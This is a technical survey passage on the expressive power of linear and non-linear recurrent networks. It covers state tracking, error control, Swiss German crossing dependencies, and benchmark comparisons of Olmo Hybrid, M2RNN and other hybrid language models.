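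### Which separations are proved

We know that each network in the table of classes belongs where it is. The claims that one network cannot do what another can are mostly conditional:

- If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, S4, Mamba and transformers cannot track shuffles of five objects at every length.
- If NC¹ ≠ PNC¹, permutation-diagonal networks cannot solve the matrix problem that DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can.
- If PNC¹ ≠ L, linear RNNs cannot solve the path problem, which non-linear cells can solve with logarithmic precision.
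- If PNC¹ ≠ P, non-linear cells with polynomial precision can solve problems that no linear RNN can.

Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2026 that whether these classes differ has long been an open question. A proof that two of them differ would make the corresponding limit unconditional. A proof that TC⁰ equals NC¹ would remove the known obstacle for Mamba, but it would not show that Mamba can track the shuffles, since Mamba may not be able to solve every problem in TC⁰. The results of Grazzi and colleagues on parity and of Lizaire and colleagues on multiplication do not depend on these conjectures.

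### Errors that build up

A network that can express the right rule may still drift away from it over a long input. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* proves that linear recurrences cannot correct an error that moves the state from one correct value towards another. Suppose a network uses the state c for one situation and d for another, and that some string, such as the same swap twice, leaves both situations unchanged. The string takes the state h to Ah + b, and it must return both c and d to themselves, so Ac + b = c and Ad + b = d. Subtracting gives A(c − d) = c − d. So if an error has moved the state part of the way from c towards d, the error is just as large after the string as before.

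An activation function in the recurrence can shrink such errors. Compare two cells that track parity while reading a string of 1s. The linear one multiplies its state by −1, so its states should be 1 and −1. The other computes tanh(−2h), and its states should be about 0.96 and −0.96. Both start with an error, at 0.8:

```
1s read so far       0        1        2        3
-h                  0.8     -0.8      0.8     -0.8
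tanh(-2h)           0.8     -0.92     0.95    -0.96
```

Uncorrected errors can add up. A cell that counts modulo 3 should rotate its state by 120° for each symbol. If the cell learns to rotate by 121° instead, its state is off by 60° after 60 symbols, which is halfway to the position for the next answer. With an error of 0.1° per symbol, it would take 600 symbols to be off by the same amount.

The team trained networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the greatest length at which two-layer networks were still at least 90% accurate, for the best of many training runs. A dash means the network did not learn the task even at the training lengths.

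| Network | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Shuffling three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | – |
| Mamba with negative entries | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct (several reflections per token) | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Full matrix with gates set by the input | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Non-linear recurrence with tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

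Parity is a weak test because an error in a linear cell only changes sign from step to step and may never reach the boundary between the two answers. The fifth network is more interesting because it tracked three shuffled objects for at least 1,000 steps after training on 60, even though it is linear in its state. The theorem rules out error correction but doesn't establish how soon uncorrected errors will matter.

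To predict the length at which a network's accuracy would drop, the team measured how widely its states spread around their average for each situation and compared that spread with the distance between the averages. For linear recurrences that learned to track three objects, the step at which the spread reached half that distance predicted well the length at which accuracy fell below 90%, with a correlation of 0.87 on a logarithmic scale.

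For three objects, ReLU, maximum, minimum and a function that sorts pairs of entries all worked as well as tanh. Normalising the whole state did not work, although it is also non-linear. Rescaling can stop a state from growing or shrinking, but it does not correct a state that has drifted towards the wrong answer.

The theorem covers only strings that leave every situation unchanged. In an unrestricted linear cell, a word that resets the state also erases any errors in it, because it sends every old state to the same new one. A URN cannot reset its state or shrink an error, so inaccuracies in later rotations can add to existing errors.

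## What natural language requires and how linear recurrences perform on it

How much expressive power natural language requires depends on whether the task is to define a language's grammar or to predict text. Linguists have mostly asked what kind of grammar generates all the grammatical sentences and no others, with no limit on sentence length. A language model needs to predict texts of realistic length well, which depends on names, facts and events as well as grammar.

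### Crossing dependencies in Swiss German

A context-free grammar consists of rules that each replace one symbol with a string, whatever surrounds that symbol. An automaton with a single stack can recognise the same languages. A stack returns the most recent item first, which suits nested dependencies, but in some Swiss German clauses the dependencies cross:

```
mer    d'chind         em Hans     es huus       lönd    hälfe    aastriiche
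we     the children    Hans        the house     let     help     paint
       (accusative)    (dative)    (accusative)
```

The clause means "we let the children help Hans paint the house". The first object goes with the first verb, the second with the second, and the third with the third. Each verb also determines the case of its object, so "let" takes the accusative and "help" takes the dative.

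Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, used these facts to prove that no context-free grammar generates Swiss German. He considered clauses that put all the accusative objects before the dative ones and all the "let" verbs before the "help" verbs. These clauses are grammatical only if there are as many "let" verbs as accusative objects and as many "help" verbs as dative objects. If we write a letter for each kind of word, the grammatical clauses have the form aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. No context-free grammar generates this set, because the c's must be matched with the a's, which are beneath the b's on a stack.

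A simple language can contain a complicated subset, so this is not yet a proof about the whole language. For example, the set of all strings of a's, then b's, then c's, then d's is regular, and it contains every string of the form aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. Shieber therefore uses a regular pattern to pick out the clauses. Selecting with a regular pattern and replacing words with letters both keep a context-free language context-free, so if Swiss German were context-free, the selected set would be too. It doesn't matter that Swiss German also allows other word orders.

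Case marking is essential to the argument. Dutch has the same crossing order without case marking, and Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018) point out in *Parsing Beyond CFG* that the Dutch word strings only need about as many nouns as verbs, which a context-free grammar can ensure. The Swiss German data came from four speakers of the Zürich dialect, who judged 62 clauses and agreed on the vast majority. Shieber acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment.

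In response, many linguists adopted the hypothesis that natural languages are mildly context-sensitive. Mildly context-sensitive grammars can generate every context-free language, plus a limited range of crossing dependencies, and a computer can still parse their sentences in polynomial time.

Linear cells don't fit neatly into this hierarchy. With exact arithmetic, they can recognise aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, which no context-free grammar can generate. Yet a linear cell in which opening and closing brackets cancel exactly cannot tell "()" from ")(", a distinction that a very small context-free grammar can make.

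### Limits on depth

Shieber's proof assumes that a clause can have any number of verbs, but speakers' judgements become weaker when embedding goes much beyond three levels. If the grammar allowed at most a hundred levels, the crossing pattern would be a finite set of strings, and the proof would fail. Shieber objects that the same reasoning would make natural languages regular, or even finite.

This is a good objection in a theory of grammar, where one general rule explains more than a separate rule for every depth. It has less force when we ask what a network needs to process real text. The same observations about Swiss German can put it beyond the context-free languages, among the regular ones or among the finite ones, depending on which limits we ignore. A network with a fixed number of bits in its state can only recognise regular languages, so the practical question is how large the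 state has to be.

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) calculated how much memory a recurrent network needs to generate nested brackets in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*. They cite studies of real text that found clauses are rarely nested more than three deep. With k types of bracket nested at most m deep, there are kᵐ possible lists of m open brackets, and the network has to tell them all apart. For 100,000 types and a depth of 3, this takes 50 bits with any type of recurrent cell.

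A general method for turning finite automata into networks would use about 10²⁰ hidden units for this task. Hewitt and colleagues designed an LSTM that needs only 150, and proved that no network's size can grow more slowly with k and m. They also found that trained LSTMs of about the predicted size worked well on strings longer than those in training.

Their LSTM uses its gates to maintain a stack, but an input-dependent linear cell can also do this. In the example below, the codes for "(" and "[" are 1 and 2, and the state has room for three open brackets:

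```
read       state
           (0, 0, 0)
(          (1, 0, 0)
[          (2, 1, 0)
]          (1, 0, 0)
)          (0, 0, 0)
```

An opening bracket moves every entry one place to the right and adds its code at the front, and a closing bracket moves every entry one place to the left. Both are affine operations on the state, though a URN could not use this scheme because discarding an entry does not preserve the length of the state vector. With 17 binary digits for each code, 51 numbers can store three open brackets, each of any of 100,000 types. So at the depths found in real text, nesting alone is no reason to put an activation function in the recurrence.

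### State tracking and recall

Predicting text also requires skills that have little to do with grammar. A model needs state tracking to follow a chess game, the values of variables in a program, or who has which object in a story, and it needs recall to answer a question about a name given forty pages earlier. In the Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues illustrate both skills with short programs. After a long series of swaps among five variables, a variable's value depends on the order of all the swaps, whereas finding the 36th entry in a list of bits only requires looking it up.

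Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of attention and a linear recurrence can track a variable through many swaps and then use its value to choose an entry from a long list, a task that neither can solve alone. Linear RNNs with suitable matrices can track the variable, but their fixed-size state cannot hold a list of unlimited length. Transformers can look up any earlier token, but if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as is widely conjectured, a transformer of fixed depth cannot track the variable at every length. This limit doesn't apply if the transformer can write out intermediate steps before it answers, though that takes extra time. In the hybrid, the recurrence computes the variable's final value and attention looks up the matching entry.

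The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. The linear recurrence was Gated DeltaNet, which is DeltaNet with an extra factor that makes the whole state fade. With negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet tracked the variables almost perfectly at every length tested, while the transformer quickly failed. Without negative eigenvalues, it was right only 22% of the time after 128 updates, when guessing would give 20%. On recall from a list of 128 bits, Gated DeltaNet was right 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and the transformer was nearly perfect. The hybrid was almost perfect on the combined task, but without negative eigenvalues its accuracy fell to 57% at the greatest length.

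### Learning to track state from code

In most tests of state tracking, the network receives the correct state after every step during training. Language models instead learn by predicting the next token, and text seldom gives the full state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* uses transcripts of Python sessions in which commands shuffle five variables and an occasional print statement shows part of the state.

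The team trained three models with 280 million parameters each: a transformer, DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, and DeltaNet without them. The training transcripts had up to 64 commands, with gaps of up to 8 commands between print statements, and the test transcripts had 128 commands, with a print statement only every 16. Only DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked the variables reliably in all five training runs. A pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, also failed to learn full shuffles from further training unless a print statement followed every command.

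The researchers also found where the successful network did the tracking. Because the recurrence has a simple form, they knew to look for heads that set β to 2, the value DeltaNet needs for a swap. Only one head in the network did so consistently. Reducing the range of β in that head lowered the network's accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in its layer had no effect.

Real programs are harder to follow because the reader often cannot see what happened. For example, a line may swap two variables only if a random number is below one half. The network then has to track a probability for each possible state, which together are called a belief. An uncertain step multiplies the belief by a matrix, which a linear cell can do. When a print statement rules out some states, the network should set their probabilities to zero and divide the others by their new total, which is a nonlinear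 operation.

A linear cell can leave the division to the readout, but its state may then shrink towards zero. In the example below, each uncertain step moves the system into state 1 with probability one half, and an observation then rules state 1 out:

```
                   linear cell            correct belief
start              (0,   1/2, 1/2)        (0,   1/2, 1/2)
uncertain step     (1/2, 1/4, 1/4)        (1/2, 1/4, 1/4)
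not state 1        (0,   1/4, 1/4)        (0,   1/2, 1/2)
uncertain step     (1/4, 1/8, 1/8)        (1/2, 1/4, 1/4)
not state 1        (0,   1/8, 1/8)        (0,   1/2, 1/2)
```

The readout can still recover the belief by dividing by the total, but after about 150 rounds the numbers are too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic. Doubling the state at every observation would fix this in the example, but in general the right scaling factor depends on the current belief, and a linear cell's matrix cannot depend on its state.

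A smaller state that stores only the probability of each value for each variable has a similar problem. For five variables it has 25 numbers instead of 120, and a print statement can write a 1 directly into the relevant entry. But suppose the program repeatedly swaps the second and third variables with probability one half and then prints the second, and each print shows that its value hasn't changed. The third variable's value can't have changed either, but the cell halves the probability it stores for that value every time.

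These examples show that two natural designs fail, but they don't show that every linear RNN must. The main experiments also don't include a non-linear RNN for comparison. The non-linearity that the first design lacks is mild. If the state were rescaled, as Ebrahimi and Memisevic describe, each phrase would still have a single matrix, up to scale. Bernardy and Lappin wanted this property from a network without activation functions.

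### Olmo Hybrid and the transformer

Larger experiments compare different recurrences inside otherwise non-linear language models. Even the models without attention have normalisation, gates, and MLPs with activation functions. The results are therefore evidence about whether the recurrence itself needs an activation function, but they cannot show whether a purely linear network like the URN could model language well.

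Olmo Hybrid is nearly the same as the transformer Olmo 3, except that Gated DeltaNet replaces attention in three quarters of its layers. In Olmo 3, those layers can only attend to the most recent 4,096 tokens, so the recurrence replaced short-range attention rather than full attention. The table compares the two models. The task scores were measured at the end of pretraining, and the scores on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, were measured after further training.

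| | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Tokens behind the perplexity figure | 5.9 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Perplexity on held-out text | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

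During pretraining, Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. After a further stage of training, it outscored Olmo 3 in all five groups of tasks, but the two models' training differed more at that stage. Merrill and colleagues report a 14-point gain on RULER at 64,000 tokens, but more than half of it came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts. The table gives both models' scores with the same method.

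Smaller models allow a more controlled comparison. The next table gives their average error on mathematics, code and question answering in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. All the models nominally had 1 billion parameters, and the hybrids used attention in one layer out of four.

| Recurrence | No attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 0.677 | 0.669 |
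| Gated DeltaNet, positive eigenvalues only | 0.674 | 0.667 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

The transformer scored 0.682. The models' actual sizes varied, though. The hybrid with a nominal 760 million parameters, for instance, had 948 million. To account for this, Merrill and colleagues fitted curves that predict loss from the true size and the amount of data. The curves suggest that a 7-billion-parameter hybrid needs 1.7 times less data than a transformer to reach the same loss. But for a training budget of 10²² operations, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

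Merrill and colleagues suggest that hybrids learn faster because they can express more of the many small tasks involved in predicting text. The table gives little support to this explanation, since negative eigenvalues made almost no difference here, even though they determined whether the models could track state in the synthetic tests. As Merrill and colleagues acknowledge, some other property of Gated DeltaNet may be responsible. Exact state tracking may also matter in too few places to affect an average over ordinary text.

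### A non-linear recurrence at scale

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, tested whether an activation function in the recurrence helps. Their cell has a matrix H as its state and updates it in two steps:

```
Z  = tanh(H W + k vᵀ)
H' = f H + (1 - f) Z
```

The matrix W is the same at every step, while the vectors k and v and the forget gate f depend on the input. The team trained models on 100 billion tokens. Each model has 7 billion parameters, of which 1.1 billion are active for any one token. The hybrids have one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. Recall is the average score on six tests of finding information in real documents.

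| Model | Perplexity on Wikitext | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5 |
| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 41.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 42.2 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 37.9 |
| Hybrid Mamba-2 | 13.10 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid Gated DeltaNet | 13.51 | 51.4 |
| Hybrid M²RNN | 13.00 | 55.6 |
| Hybrid Gated DeltaNet with one M²RNN layer | 13.07 | 54.2 |

Without attention, M²RNN predicts text about as well as the linear recurrences but is worse at recall, perhaps because Gated DeltaNet's state is three times larger. The hybrid M²RNN has the lowest perplexity in the table, but it leads the Mamba-2 hybrid by only 0.10, while the two linear hybrids differ by 0.41. The choice of linear recurrence therefore mattered more than adding a tanh. The cells also differ in several other ways, and Mishra and colleagues did not train an M²RNN without its tanh, so we can't tell how much the activation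 function contributes. The transformer may also be a weak baseline, since it did worse than the GRU, whereas the paper cites earlier work in which GRUs did worse than transformers.

The experiments help explain why older non-linear networks fell behind. Among models with 410 million parameters, a simple tanh network with 1,360 numbers in its state had a perplexity of 33.45. Enlarging the state to a matrix with 86,016 numbers reduced this to 26.41, adding only a forget gate reduced it to 26.95, and doing both reduced it to 22.97. All four versions had the activation function, so it was not the main obstacle.

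The non-linear cells were clearly better at state tracking. After training on sequences of 128 shuffles of three objects, M²RNN and the GRU were at least 99.5% accurate on sequences of 512. A version of DeltaNet with two reflections per token was nearly perfect up to 256 but got worse beyond that. Gated DeltaNet did not learn the task at all, even with negative eigenvalues. It had tracked five variables in Merrill and colleagues' programs, but those used only swaps, so one reflection per token was enough.

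### Training non-linear recurrences in parallel

The main cost of an activation function in the recurrence is training time, because a parallel scan no longer works. Methods called DEER, ELK and ParaRNN get around this with Newton's method. They guess all the states at once, replace the cell with a linear approximation around each guess, solve the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan, and repeat. For the cell h' = tanh(h + 1), starting from 0, two rounds give the first three states correct to two decimal places:

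```
                1st      2nd      3rd
first guess     0        0        0
round 1         0.76     1.08     1.22
round 2         0.76     0.94     0.96
exact           0.76     0.94     0.96
```

With a large state, the matrices of derivatives take up a lot of memory. ParaRNN avoids this by requiring diagonal matrices, which limits what the cell can compute. The number of rounds is also hard to predict, and Mishra and colleagues argue that processing the text in order may be faster. They solve this by using the non-linear cell sparingly. Replacing one of the recurrent layers in the Gated DeltaNet hybrid with M²RNN gave most of the improvement in perplexity and slowed training by at most 6%.

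### Hybrids in use

By spring 2026, several developers had released open-weight models that combine linear recurrences with attention. Merrill and colleagues describe how some of them divide their layers:

| Model | Linear recurrence | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | 8% of layers |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 15% of layers |
| Kimi Linear | A variant of DeltaNet | 25% of layers |
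| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet | 25% of layers |
| Falcon H1 | Mamba-2 | In every layer, alongside the recurrence |

Olmo Hybrid scored well above Falcon Mamba and xLSTM, two open models with no attention, though the models were trained on different data. Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 are also hybrids with Gated DeltaNet. The recurrent layers in these two models and in Kimi Linear do not use negative eigenvalues, which were necessary for success in the state-tracking tests.
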